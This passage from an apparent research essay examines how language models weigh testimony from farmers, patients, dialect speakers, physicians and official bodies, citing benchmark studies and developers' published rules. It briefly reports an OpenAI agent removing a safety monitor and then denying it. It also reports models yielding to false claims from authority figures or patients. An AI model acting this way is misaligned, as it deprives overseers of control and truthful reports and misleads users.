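The improvement is surprisingly large. The scientific forecasts fell 0.50 short of a perfect score of 1, and the local ones 0.63 short. If the two err independently on both wet and dry days, no fixed rule for combining their yes-or-no answers can score above 1 − (0.50 × 0.63), or about 0.69, however often it rains. The system's score of 0.79 suggests that it used other information, perhaps about the conditions in which each forecast tends to be right. If so, a model that gave farmers' forecasts one fixed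 weight would miss much of what they could add.

The result can also depend on which weather data the forecasts are checked against. *The performance of Climate Information Service in delivering scientific, local, and hybrid* (Sutanto, Paparrizos and colleagues, 2024) found that farmers' forecasts in Bangladesh did slightly better than scientific ones when compared with ERA5, a dataset that reconstructs past weather. When rain gauges were used instead, performance fell by almost half because of false alarms. The test put the scientific forecasts at some disadvantage because it used a version with less local detail than the one in the farmers' app. The farmers thought the scientific forecasts were more accurate than their own.

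In *Techniques and skills of indigenous weather and seasonal climate forecast*, an earlier study in northern Ghana, farmers sent in forecasts by phone and recorded the rain themselves. On average, the farmers and the national weather agency each forecast about one in three daily rainfall events correctly. Neither group's next-day forecasts deserved great confidence, and the agency's official status was no reason to prefer its forecasts.

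Local practice can also be worse than the scientific alternative. Gakhar, Bharti and Sahoo report that rice farmers in the Indian state of Odisha who followed fertiliser advice from a web tool had yields 17–19% higher than with traditional practice. The International Rice Research Institute both developed the tool and published these figures, and farmers who chose to follow the advice may have differed in other ways. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that traditional practice is the best method. A false forecast of rain can also directly harm farmers who sow because of it.

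Even a good record can go out of date. Climate change may remove the insects that farmers watch or change the weather that used to follow a sign. The record then shows only that the method worked in the past. To judge whether it still works, listeners need some idea of why it did.

### What models know about traditional medicine

A model has to represent a local expert's tradition correctly before it can weigh that person's word against other evidence. *TreeProbe* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this for Tibetan medicine, which attributes illness to an imbalance of three humours. Its 4,719 questions were based on the tradition's founding text, and Tibetan physicians helped check the answers. Guessing would get 25% of the multiple-choice questions right. Without being shown an example, the best of six models got 60.6% right, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 40.6%.

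Each of these questions had three wrong options. One misused Tibetan concepts, and the other two were the answers that Chinese medicine and biomedicine would give. The researchers took the logarithm of the ratio of outside errors to Tibetan ones. All the results were above zero, which they interpreted as a systematic drift towards outside systems.

But two of the three wrong options came from outside, so a model that chose among them at random would score log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. Some measured scores were lower. The highest, Claude's 0.91, means about 71% of its errors came from outside, compared with 67% by chance. Most of the pattern could therefore come from the design of the test.

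A follow-up test provides better evidence. For questions that a model had already answered correctly, the researchers offered a correct treatment from each of the three systems and specified a Tibetan setting. Four models kept the Tibetan answer 72–85% of the time, compared with about 58% for Claude and 50% for DeepSeek. Claude and DeepSeek had the lowest scores on the original questions, so they had probably guessed more of their right answers. But guessing is a less likely explanation for DeepSeek's choices when the researchers replaced the Chinese treatment with one that was wrong even in Chinese medicine. DeepSeek chose that treatment 40.5% of the time and the Tibetan answer only 24%.

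These results show how faithfully a model represents Tibetan medicine, not whether the treatments work. A biomedical answer to a question about the Tibetan tradition is a mistake, but the same answer might be right for a sick person. A model could also describe a remedy perfectly and still endanger someone by recommending it. The researchers removed questions that readers might take as instructions for risky treatments.

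Fluent language can hide a lack of knowledge. Most of the models wrote good Tibetan but scored much lower for accuracy and completeness. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and Anyanwu, 2026) used questions drawn from Igbo cultural sources in Nigeria and checked by native speakers. Most models lacked the cultural knowledge even when asked in English, so better translation alone would not fix the problem.

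Models can also know different things from practitioners. *TCMQA* (2026) compared 29 models with licensed practitioners of Chinese medicine, who also rated how difficult the questions were. The practitioners' accuracy fell by 57 percentage points from the easiest questions to the hardest, while almost every model's accuracy stayed about the same. The practitioners beat all but two models on the easiest questions but did worse than a small model on the hardest.

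The practitioners' ratings were a good guide to which questions they could answer, so a model could defer to them more on the questions they found easy, even if its overall score is higher than theirs. If farmers judge their own limits equally well, a model would learn more from one who says "I'm certain about this field, but not about the next valley" than from farmers' average accuracy.

### Who decides what counts as a good answer

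In many tests of local knowledge, local people don't mark the answers. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) describes a test of farming advice in which agronomists rated the models' answers. *BhashaBench V1* (2025), which covers Indian farming and Ayurvedic medicine among other subjects, relies on professional examination standards and acknowledges that these may favour formal education over experience. If the examiners overlook something, a model can overlook it too and still score well.

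In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Lalani and colleagues, 2025), community members and local organisations in India helped decide which health questions to ask and how to score the answers. They can judge whether advice makes sense in their lives, but their approval doesn't show that a treatment works.

Field results provide a more independent check. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* sets out a randomised trial of Farmer.Chat, a chatbot that gives farming advice, in 600 Kenyan villages. The trial will measure yields and household income as well as farmers' knowledge. Early observations in Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* suggest that farmers trust the chatbot more when its advice matches their own experience. This is a sensible check if their experience is sound, but it could make them reject a useful correction.

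*Expert Assessment* (2025) warns that AI systems may contradict local environmental knowledge without acknowledging the conflict, so users might never learn that there was a second opinion to consider. This warning is expert opinion rather than a measurement of how often the problem occurs.

None of these tests measured how much weight a model gives a real local expert whose record it can read. The rain-gauge studies offer a way to measure this. Researchers could show a model a farmer's past forecasts and the rain that followed, then add a new forecast from the farmer and a conflicting one from the weather agency. Swapping the names and the stated methods, as Guan did, would show whether the model followed the record or the forecaster's status.

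### Communities that keep their knowledge to themselves

A written record would help some local experts, but not every community wants its knowledge in a model. In its *EMRIP19* (2026) statement to a United Nations meeting in July 2026, the Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus objected that others were collecting Indigenous languages, oral histories and community data without consent. It said that one person clicking a box can't give consent for knowledge that belongs to a whole community. ICT's *Indigenous land defenders are being killed and AI is scraping their knowledge* reports a similar warning about medicinal knowledge and traditional stories.

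Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that Indigenous peoples should govern how others collect and use data about them, including their knowledge. *IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of rules that put it into practice. First Nations in Canada use the OCAP principles of ownership, control, access and possession. The international CARE principles are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics.

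Some communities have enforced such rules. Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand, turned down companies that offered to buy its recordings and wrote its own licence for its language data. According to Context, it has also built its own speech-recognition technology. The Algonquian Dictionaries Project in Canada demanded that AI repositories delete data taken from it improperly.

Control can include credit. Inuit partners in the IKTRACE project wanted language and terms to be properly attributed, for example by naming the Elder who developed a new word. Attribution also matters for credibility, because a model can't connect a claim with a person's record if the training text leaves out the person's name. The project used software to find Indigenous knowledge in 417 published documents about the Canadian Arctic. Experts who work closely with Indigenous communities checked samples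 of the results, but the communities have yet to validate the results themselves.

An opinion article in a United Nations magazine (2026) argues that communities should be able to keep some knowledge from being digitised at all. Withholding knowledge limits what a model can learn, but it does not have to make the model discount the community's experts. A model would be wrong to treat the missing information as evidence that the community has nothing to say, or to fill the gap with an outsider's account presented as the community's own. A better answer would say that the community may hold relevant knowledge and direct the user to people the community has authorised to speak.

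Secrecy gives outsiders less reason to trust a claim, because nobody can check it. But a community can let others test its forecasts without revealing how it makes them. A village could publish its forecast before each rainy season, and anyone could compare it with rain gauge readings. A good record over enough seasons would be a reason for a model to defer to the village's forecasts, even if the village never explained its method.

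## Patients and dialect speakers: whether style changes who is believed

No instrument can measure another person's headache, so doctors have to rely on what patients tell them. So do language models when people ask them for medical advice. One person may describe a headache calmly and precisely, while another with the same headache makes typing errors, sounds unsure or uses a dialect that few textbooks use.

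### What patients know about their own illness

Patients are experts in much the same way as hill farmers. Someone who has had migraines for twenty years knows what the pain feels like, how long it lasts and what tends to come before it. The patient's word is also almost the only evidence of whether it hurts now.

This expertise weakens when patients move from what they have felt to what caused it. A man with chest pain can report that it spreads to his left arm, but he needs tests to find out whether he is having a heart attack. Even "the tablets help my headaches" is partly a claim about causes, since many headaches go away without treatment.

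Residents of Flint, Michigan, were in a similar position when their city began taking its water from a polluted river. They reported that their tap water was discoloured and smelled of sewage, and officials repeatedly dismissed them. They were right about what they could see and smell, but it took academic researchers to discover the high levels of lead. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) uses the case as an example of testimonial injustice.

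As with the farmers, how much weight a patient's word deserves depends on the question. Suppose a patient and a doctor disagree, their errors are independent, and the hearer starts at even odds. The patient is right 95% of the time about whether pain woke them last night, while the doctor, who has only brief notes, is right 60% of the time. The odds are then 19 to 1.5 in the patient's favour, which means a 93% probability that the patient is right. If the question is whether the pain comes from the heart, the patient is right 60% of the time and the doctor 90%, so the odds are 1.5 to 9 and the probability that the patient is right is 14%.

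### The same symptoms in a different style

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether the style of a patient's message changes the advice a model gives. They used 61 questions from cancer patients, with invented medical records, and 147 health questions from Reddit, leaving out sex-specific conditions. They rewrote each message in nine ways meant to preserve the clinical facts. Two rewrites swapped or removed the patient's gender, and two made the patient sound uncertain or more dramatic. The other five added typing errors, exclamation marks or extra spaces, or put the whole message in lower or upper case.

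Four models answered the messages: GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and a medical model. The researchers recorded whether the advice in each answer was to manage at home, see a clinician or have a test or referral. They subtracted from each result the variation they found when they repeated the original message.

On average, rewriting a message changed the advice on managing at home about seven percentage points more often than repeating the original did. The increase was 13 points for dramatic wording, 10 for uncertain wording and 7 for typing errors. The rewrites also led the models to wrongly recommend staying at home about four points more often, judging by clinicians' answers. Overall accuracy did not change, so the models presumably made fewer mistakes of other kinds.

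Women fared worse than men on the most serious errors. After most rewrites, the models were more likely to stop advising women than men to see a clinician, including women who needed to. Advice about managing at home changed more often for men, but the models more often wrongly told women to stay at home. When the rewrite added extra spaces, the models' error rate was about seven percentage points higher for women than for men. Similar gaps appeared when the researchers removed all signs of gender and grouped patients by the gender the model guessed.

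These results don't show that the models disbelieved anyone. Extra spaces aren't evidence of whether a patient is right, so a model that changes its advice because of them is probably just unreliable. Uncertain wording is different, because "I think I had a fever" is weaker evidence than "I had a fever", and a model should give it less weight. Gourabathina and colleagues say they set out to show that advice changes, and they say a given rewrite won't reliably push it in one direction.

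A follow-up supports this caution. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave similar cases to ten physicians and five models, including GPT-4o. This time most of the models tended to recommend unnecessary care, and the rewrites often strengthened that tendency. If models simply disbelieved patients who sounded dramatic, we would expect them to have sent fewer of those patients to a doctor in both studies.

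GPT-4o matched the physicians on the original messages, with 91.7% accuracy against their 90.5%, but dramatic wording lowered its accuracy by 10 points. When the researchers considered only cases where most physicians gave the same advice before and after a rewrite, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points on average and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13. The physicians' stability here means little, because the researchers chose the cases for it, but the models' drops in accuracy are harder to justify. Neither study included the newest models.

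### Worse service without disbelief

A model disbelieves a patient if it assigns a low probability to the symptom they report. It serves the patient badly if its answer is less accurate, complete or polite than the one it would give someone else. A model can believe every word of a badly typed message and still misunderstand it, or doubt a symptom but respond well by recommending a test that would settle the matter. Studies of medical advice record only the final recommendation, so they measure how well the model serves patients, and readers can only guess whether it believed them.

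The difference helps explain why other experiments found only weak effects of gender and age. Schuster and colleagues found that most models slightly favored claims from women and older people when the facts were invented. A model could be slightly more likely to accept a date of birth from a woman and still be less likely to send her to a clinician.

A test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant, comes closer to measuring credibility. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes 60 medical cases presented under 16 conditions, which varied details such as the patient's race and gender and whether someone played down the symptoms. Race and gender had no significant effect, though a test with only 60 cases could miss a modest effect. When family or friends played down the symptoms, the odds of a changed recommendation in borderline cases were almost 12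 times as high, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care. A relative or friend who has seen the patient offers some evidence, but the patient usually knows more about their own pain.

### Doctors' mistakes and patients' mistakes

Researchers can compare the weight a model gives a doctor's word and a patient's by having each make the same false claim. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) came close to this, using 500 medical questions and five open models. After a model answered correctly, a user who claimed to be a physician, a medical student, a nurse or a layperson contradicted it with a false claim. A licensed physician had checked these false claims. The table shows how often the models gave in.

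| Model | Layperson | Nurse | Medical student | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.9% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 5.1% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 7.4% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.2% | 7.5% | 12.6% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 9.8% | 13.2% | 12.7% | 20.8% |
| All five | 5.1% | 5.8% | 8.2% | 9.0% |

After accounting for differences between questions and models, the odds of a model giving in were 2.6 times as high for a physician as for a layperson. Some gap is reasonable because the questions were about general medical knowledge, where a physician is more often right. But a student also swayed the models more than a nurse did, which is harder to justify because nurses have practised on real patients. None of the claims concerned the user's own symptoms, so the experiment can't show whether models would wrongly prefer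 a physician's word about those.

A model can also err by ignoring good advice, which tests that use only false claims can't detect. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested both correct and incorrect advice on 308 exam-style questions. When a medical student gave the correct answer, GPT-4o's accuracy was 3.2 points lower than with no advice, and Claude Sonnet 5's was 4.2 points lower. When a specialist gave it, the models' accuracy was 10.1 and 8.8 points higher.

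The drops amount to only about 10 and 13 questions, but a rise would have made more sense. Each question had five options, so if a student is right more than a fifth of the time, their choice is some evidence for that answer. The models treated it as slight evidence against the answer, which is testimonial discounting. GPT-4o did the same with doctors at rural community hospitals. Their correct answers lowered its accuracy by 3.6 points, while correct answers from a prestigious centre raised it by 3.2. Claude Sonnet 5 hardly distinguished between the hospitals.

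A sound explanation helped more than rank. GPT-4o corrected 58% of its mistakes when a medical student gave the right answer with a sound explanation, but only 36.4% when a specialist gave the answer alone. This is encouraging for patients, who can explain what they have noticed even without a title. But the models also abandoned about 30% of their correct decisions when given plausible explanations that the researchers had invented for wrong answers.

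Smaller models can defer to rank far more. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) added a wrong hint to medical exam questions. When the hint came from a board-certified physician, accuracy fell to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B. The same hint from a first-year student had almost no effect. In an earlier study by the same group, *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026), a correct hint from a physician raised one small DeepSeek model's accuracy by 38 points, and a wrong one lowered it by 36.

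Joswin and colleagues argue that authority erases the correct answer inside the model. They trained probes to identify the correct answer from the model's internal activity on questions without a hint. On questions where the physician changed Gemma's answer, the probes' success rate fell from over 90% to about 5% in the later layers. "Erases" may be too strong, because a probe that detects which option the model is about to choose would fail in the same way. In one example, Gemma correctly worked out the test results to expect from a man with untreated diabetes, then chose the physician's option, which contradicted them.

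*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reached a different conclusion about rank. The models it tested agreed with wrong opinions whatever expertise the user claimed, and "I believe" swayed them more than "they believe". Joswin and colleagues note that the earlier experiment put the opinion before the question, while theirs put it afterwards. The difference between first and third person matters when comparing doctors with patients, because patients usually speak for themselves, while a model may read a doctor's opinion in someone else's words.

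Models can also trust patients too much. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) describes an elderly man with leukaemia whose AI convinced him, wrongly, that he had a rare complication and that his doctor's treatment would make it worse. By the time he agreed to treatment, it was too late to save him.

The researchers tested nine models on 1,391 cases. A simulated patient described the symptoms, heard the model's diagnosis, and then insisted on a wrong one over three turns without adding any medical information. The models adopted the patient's diagnosis 23.2% of the time. When the patient's diagnosis was a plausible alternative, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 10.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 15.7%. In half of its conversations, Gemma-3-27B accepted diseases that the researchers had made up, while Claude never did. These rates aren't comparable with those in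 the table above, because diagnosis is a harder task and the patients pressed the models for longer.

The most persuasive patients said that their illness was rare and that doctors had dismissed them for years. The models adopted their diagnosis 43% of the time. Real patients with rare diseases often wait years for a diagnosis, so a history of dismissal is a reason to suspect that doctors have missed something. But it is hardly evidence for the particular disease the patient names. A good response would take the symptoms seriously and reconsider other diagnoses.

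### Judging people by their dialect

Linguists have long studied prejudice against dialects with the matched-guise method, in which listeners hear recordings in different dialects and judge the speakers. In a 2024 *Nature* study, Hofmann and colleagues adapted this method for language models. They used tweets in African American Language, also called African American English, and versions with the same meaning in standard American English. Without mentioning race, they asked models to describe each text's author.

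The models associated African American Language with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs. In imaginary criminal trials, where the only evidence was something the defendant had said or written, the models were more likely to convict speakers of the dialect and more likely to sentence them to death for murder.

But when the researchers mentioned race openly, the models described African Americans fairly positively. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) reports that this gap between overt and covert attitudes was especially large in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were trained with human feedback. That training may have taught the models what not to say about a named group without changing what they associated with its speech.

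Such associations resemble the prejudices behind what Fricker calls testimonial injustice. But the study measured only these associations and did not test whether models would accept a speaker's report of, say, chest pain.

Later work suggests that dialect bias depends partly on how texts are presented to a model. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate the writers of matched tweets, either separately or together, and found more bias when the two versions appeared together. Preference tuning also compares texts in pairs, and reward models often scored African American Language lower in work by Mire and colleagues that Haq and Saldías cite, so this tuning could strengthen the bias.

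Haq and Saldías studied how well models serve users. They asked two open models to complete sentences about race, gender, religion and politics for users who either stated their identity or wrote in a dialect. The models refused more often when users said they were Black, but almost never refused requests written in African American Language or Singaporean English. Answers to dialect users were also slightly closer to the original Wikipedia text, though more negative in tone. By some measures, then, dialect users got better service.

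This experiment represented each dialect with one short instruction, and the African American version began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this". The models may have reacted to that informal phrasing more than to the dialect. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), which applies the matched-guise method to housing decisions, has a similar problem. A language model wrote its Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin texts, and although two native speakers checked them, the texts may still differ from how Nigerians write.

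The split between overt and covert attitudes also limits what experiments with stated gender or age can show. A model that barely reacts to the words "a woman aged 70" might still react to how a particular woman of 70 writes. To test directly whether dialect affects belief, researchers could write one symptom report in two dialects, pair each version with the same contradictory clinic note, and ask the model how likely it is that the patient had the symptom. A lower probability for one dialect would be evidence of disbelief. If the probabilities matched but one patient got worse advice, the problem would be the quality of the advice rather than disbelief.

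## Developers' written rules on official bodies and expert consensus

Several AI developers have published rules about whom a model should believe, though probably nobody at an AI company decided that a medical student should sway a model more than a nurse. The Cumbrian bentonite trial, in which farmers disagreed with both the ministry and its scientists about fenced sheep, is a useful case for comparing these rules.

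### Anthropic's constitution

In January 2026 Anthropic published a document it calls a constitution, which describes the character and conduct it wants from its model, Claude. The company uses the document in training. In the document, Anthropic says it wants Claude to base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even when this conflicts with the positions of "official scientific or government bodies", and to express exactly as much confidence as it has.

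Under this rule a ministry's statement is still evidence, often good evidence, but its official status can't settle a question. Claude could side with the farmers against both the ministry and the scientists if it judged the farmers more likely to be right about sheep.

Which sources Claude defers to then depends on how it judges reliability, and Anthropic gives it little guidance on that. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool and should be sceptical of low-quality websites, but the document has no test for recognising a low-quality website. Anthropic also compares relying on Claude to relying on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, and adds that such trust should depend on how reliable the source is. That aim is sound, but it doesn't tell Claude how much weight to give, for example, a hill farmer's account.

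Claude may learn about sources from more than the constitution, because Anthropic also trains it on narrower guidelines. In its announcement of the constitution, Anthropic says that these guidelines often contain detailed knowledge that Claude lacks, and that they should never conflict with the constitution. A guideline on medical questions could name preferred sources without such a conflict.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

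OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, went into more detail about sources in its October 2025 version. OpenAI (2025) told its models to answer factual questions from reliable sources and to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On topics with several sides, models were to give each side attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support".

Widely accepted views are often well supported by evidence, but OpenAI didn't explain what a model should do when they aren't. Suppose that nine pages repeat the ministry's plan for the fenced plots and one records the farmers' objection. A model that goes by acceptance would give the objection about a tenth of its answer, but the objection deserves most of the answer if farmers are right about such things nine times in ten.

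These passages give government bodies no special rank, so if a ministry contradicted well-supported research, the model should emphasise the research. In Cumbria, though, the ministry and the scientists agreed, and the farmers had no published study to cite. A model that followed the rule might have mentioned the farmers briefly or left them out.

Two other examples in the 2025 version protect speakers. The first has a model grade the same proof twice, under the names Mike and Maria, and requires the same score. This rules out the identity prejudice behind Fricker's testimonial injustice. The second calls for a respectful description of the jirga, a traditional council of elders in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Neither would do much for farmers whose knowledge a model discounts because nobody wrote it down.

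OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five underlying values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), objectivity remains a default. Users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because they seem likely to prefer it. Someone who sounds suspicious of health agencies should therefore get the same facts as anyone else.

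None of the changes Newsroom America lists is about which sources to believe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, though OpenAI had removed a section telling the model to be curious. So the 2025 wording is probably still a fair guide to what OpenAI means by objectivity.

The new version covers decisions more fully. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model should point out consequences the user may have overlooked, then leave the choice to the user. A farmer who rejected official advice about grazing would decide how to graze the flock, even if the model still rated the advice as correct.

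OpenAI also ranks those who can give a model instructions (OpenAI, developers and users) in what it calls a chain of command. It says it doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. The ranking concerns obedience rather than belief, so a model can treat a ministry's web page as strong evidence even though the page has no authority to give it instructions.

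### Grok's instructions and its owner's opinions

Elon Musk's company xAI has published instructions from the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok. A system prompt is text given to the model before a conversation, so xAI can change Grok's behaviour quickly without retraining it. In about May 2025, xAI told Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. Fortune (2025) reported in July that xAI had since told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Days later, according to The Decoder, xAI added that Grok should not "blindly trust" secondary sources such as the mainstream media.

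Taken literally, much of this is reasonable. Blind trust is a mistake with any source, and a model can give an agency's statements a lot of weight without automatically deferring to them. But the July instructions single out the media for suspicion without helping Grok tell careful outlets from careless ones, so Grok could discount the careful ones far too much.

The Decoder reports that the prompt for Grok 4 called for a "distribution of sources representing all parties and stakeholders" on contentious topics. Of these companies' rules, this one most clearly covers the Cumbrian farmers, because they were stakeholders. Under this rule, Grok would read their objection but would still have to decide how much weight to give it.

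In practice, Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's views when answering questions on sensitive topics. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that when the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked Grok about Israel and Palestine, 54 of its 64 citations referred to Musk's views. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced the behaviour on the first attempt by asking which side Grok supported and demanding a one-word answer. Grok didn't look for Musk's opinion when users asked about the best type of mango.

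The system prompt did not tell Grok to do this. xAI said that Grok, when asked what it thought, reasoned that an AI has no opinions and looked for what the company or Musk had said. The company then instructed it to rely on independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. If xAI's explanation is right, Grok inferred whom to defer to from who owned it, and nobody could have predicted this from the written rules. The reported cases involved political and moral opinions, so they don't show that Grok would defer to Musk on a factual matter such as caesium in sheep.

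Published prompts can also be incomplete. xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts that July on an instruction that Willison could not find in the history of the company's published prompts.

### The US order on truth-seeking

Governments can influence these rules as customers. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which covers language models that federal agencies buy. The order requires these models to be truthful, to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It also requires ideological neutrality and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models should not favour.

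The order doesn't rank official bodies, researchers and local people, and its effect depends largely on which information a developer considers reliable. In the Cumbrian case, a developer's model would report a conflict if the developer considered the farmers reliable, but otherwise could present the ministry's plan as undisputed.

In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to carry out the order. They must put the two principles into their contracts and obtain materials from the seller, including a description of the model, its acceptable-use policy and a way for users to report bad answers. Officials then have documents to read and complaints to investigate, but the guidance gives them no method for deciding which answer is true when experts disagree. An agency also has an interest in the outcome if the disputed claim is its own.

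### The vaccine page

On 19 November 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, changed its web page on vaccines and autism. The agency had previously said on the page that there was no link. It now said that evidence did not support the statement that vaccines do not cause autism, because studies had not ruled out that infant vaccines might cause it. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, told the *New York Times* that he had ordered the change. Medical societies objected, and the American Academy of Pediatrics cited more than 40 studies, covering over 5.6 million people, that had found no link.

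Three simple rules for a model would have led to different answers.

| Rule | Answer before the change | Answer after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Defer to the CDC | Vaccines do not cause autism | A link has not been ruled out |
| Defer to scientific consensus | There is no link | There is no link |
| Follow the evidence | Large studies have found no link | The same, unless there is strong new evidence |

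The case for deferring to government is that health agencies employ specialists and answer to elected politicians, and that even a persuasive user would struggle to talk a model out of such a simple rule. But here the rule would have reversed the model's answer overnight. It also doesn't specify which government body to believe. A World Health Organization committee reviewed the evidence and reaffirmed in December 2025 that there was no link.

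Even "defer to the CDC" was an ambiguous instruction. The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", stayed on the page with an asterisk because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. If a search tool returned only the heading, a model would have received the opposite message from the one in the text below it. A model trained before the change might also have given the CDC's old view from memory and its new view after a search.

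Bayes' rule shows why the reason for the change matters. In an invented example, a hearer who has read the studies puts the chance of a link at 2%. If the agency's scientists would withdraw the old statement 90% of the time if there were a link and 5% of the time if there weren't, their withdrawing it has a likelihood ratio of 18 and raises the probability of a link to 27%. But if a health secretary who already believed in a link would have ordered the change whether or not there was one, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 2%, even though the web page carries the same name.

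Deferring to scientific consensus gives a stable answer here that the evidence supports. The rule is less helpful when the consensus is wrong, as it was about caesium in the Cumbrian soil, or when a model has to work out which researchers count as experts.

Following the evidence is harder for a model. In 2019 Hviid and colleagues published a study of 657,461 Danish children, about 1% of whom had an autism diagnosis. Children who had received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine were diagnosed at 0.93 times the rate of those who hadn't, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.02. The upper end of that interval would mean a 2% increase in a risk of about 1%, or roughly two extra cases per 10,000 children. No study can rule out every effect, however small, so saying that an effect is "not ruled out" can be true and still mislead.

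The evidence against a link with autism is stronger for some vaccines than for others. In 2012 the US Institute of Medicine concluded that the evidence favoured rejecting a link for the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, but was inadequate to decide either way for vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Later research narrowed that gap, including a Danish study of 1.2 million children, published in July 2025, which found no increase in autism with greater exposure to the aluminium that some of these vaccines contain. A good answer would explain such differences without presenting them as signs of a link.

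A model that follows the evidence still defers to someone, because it has to trust the Danish researchers' account of what they measured. It can also misjudge what it reads. In Pradhan and Goley's experiment, for example, implausible statistics increased the analyst's influence. A model that is bad at weighing studies might give more accurate answers by deferring to consensus.

Some parents also say that their child changed soon after a vaccination. They may well be right about when the child stopped using words, and a model should take that report seriously. The cause is harder to judge from one family. Suppose 6,000 children vaccinated at 15 months turn out to be autistic, and their parents first notice signs at times spread evenly over the child's second year. Even if the vaccine has no effect, about 500 families will notice the signs in the month after it. A model can treat all 500 reports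 of the timing as accurate without attributing the autism to the vaccine.

On this question, Anthropic's rule relies on the evidence and OpenAI's on both the evidence and the consensus, so both support answering that there is no link. Grok 4's instructions would have it consult the CDC, the medical societies and the parents, but would not determine its answer. Under the executive order, a developer could argue that scientific inquiry supports the medical societies, while an official could argue that reliable information is now contradictory because of the CDC's new page.

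### Whether training achieves what the rules describe

A chatbot's answers may not follow its developer's rules. In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe tested how well OpenAI's models followed the Model Spec, using 596 short conversations that covered 225 points in the document (*Introducing Model Spec Evals*). GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer five times from 1 to 7, and an answer passed if its median grade was 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

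Guo and Wolfe attribute the improvement partly to better training and partly to changes in the Spec since the older models were trained. They warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the test doesn't weight conversations by importance or by how often similar ones occur. The test averages fewer than three conversations per point, most of them simple, so it can't show how a model handles a dispute between an agency and a medical society.

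GPT-5 Thinking, the highest-scoring model, was also the grader. Researchers checked the grading instructions against human judgements, which reduces the risk of error. But if GPT-5 Thinking gives official sources too much weight, it might also fail to detect when another model does the same.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the October 2026 version. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that a week before the release, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. OpenAI's written rules already included honesty. Mowshowitz also criticises many of the new examples because their answers are obvious, so they would teach a model little about hard cases. A conflict between a national health agency and most medical researchers is a hard case for any model that has learned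 to treat both as reliable.

The CDC's vaccine page would make a good test. Researchers could ask a model for the probability that vaccines cause autism, first with no document, then with the page's old text, and then with its new text. They could also attribute the new text to an unknown blog. If the new text raised the model's estimate more under the CDC's name than under the blog's, the difference would measure how much credibility the model gives the agency on this question. Open models prefer government sources on invented facts, which suggests that there might be a difference, but their existing knowledge about vaccines would also limit how far their estimates moved. Researchers could then add a note that the health secretary had ordered the change, to see whether the model distinguishes the agency's scientific judgement from an instruction given to the agency.

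## Whether a calibrated and honest model can still discount a community

Anthropic wants Claude to express exactly as much confidence as it has, and OpenAI lists honesty among the values behind its Model Spec. A model could meet both standards and still give a community's claims less weight than they deserve. An invented example, in which herders and government scientists make claims about livestock in the same region, shows how.

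### Discounts that a calibration test can miss

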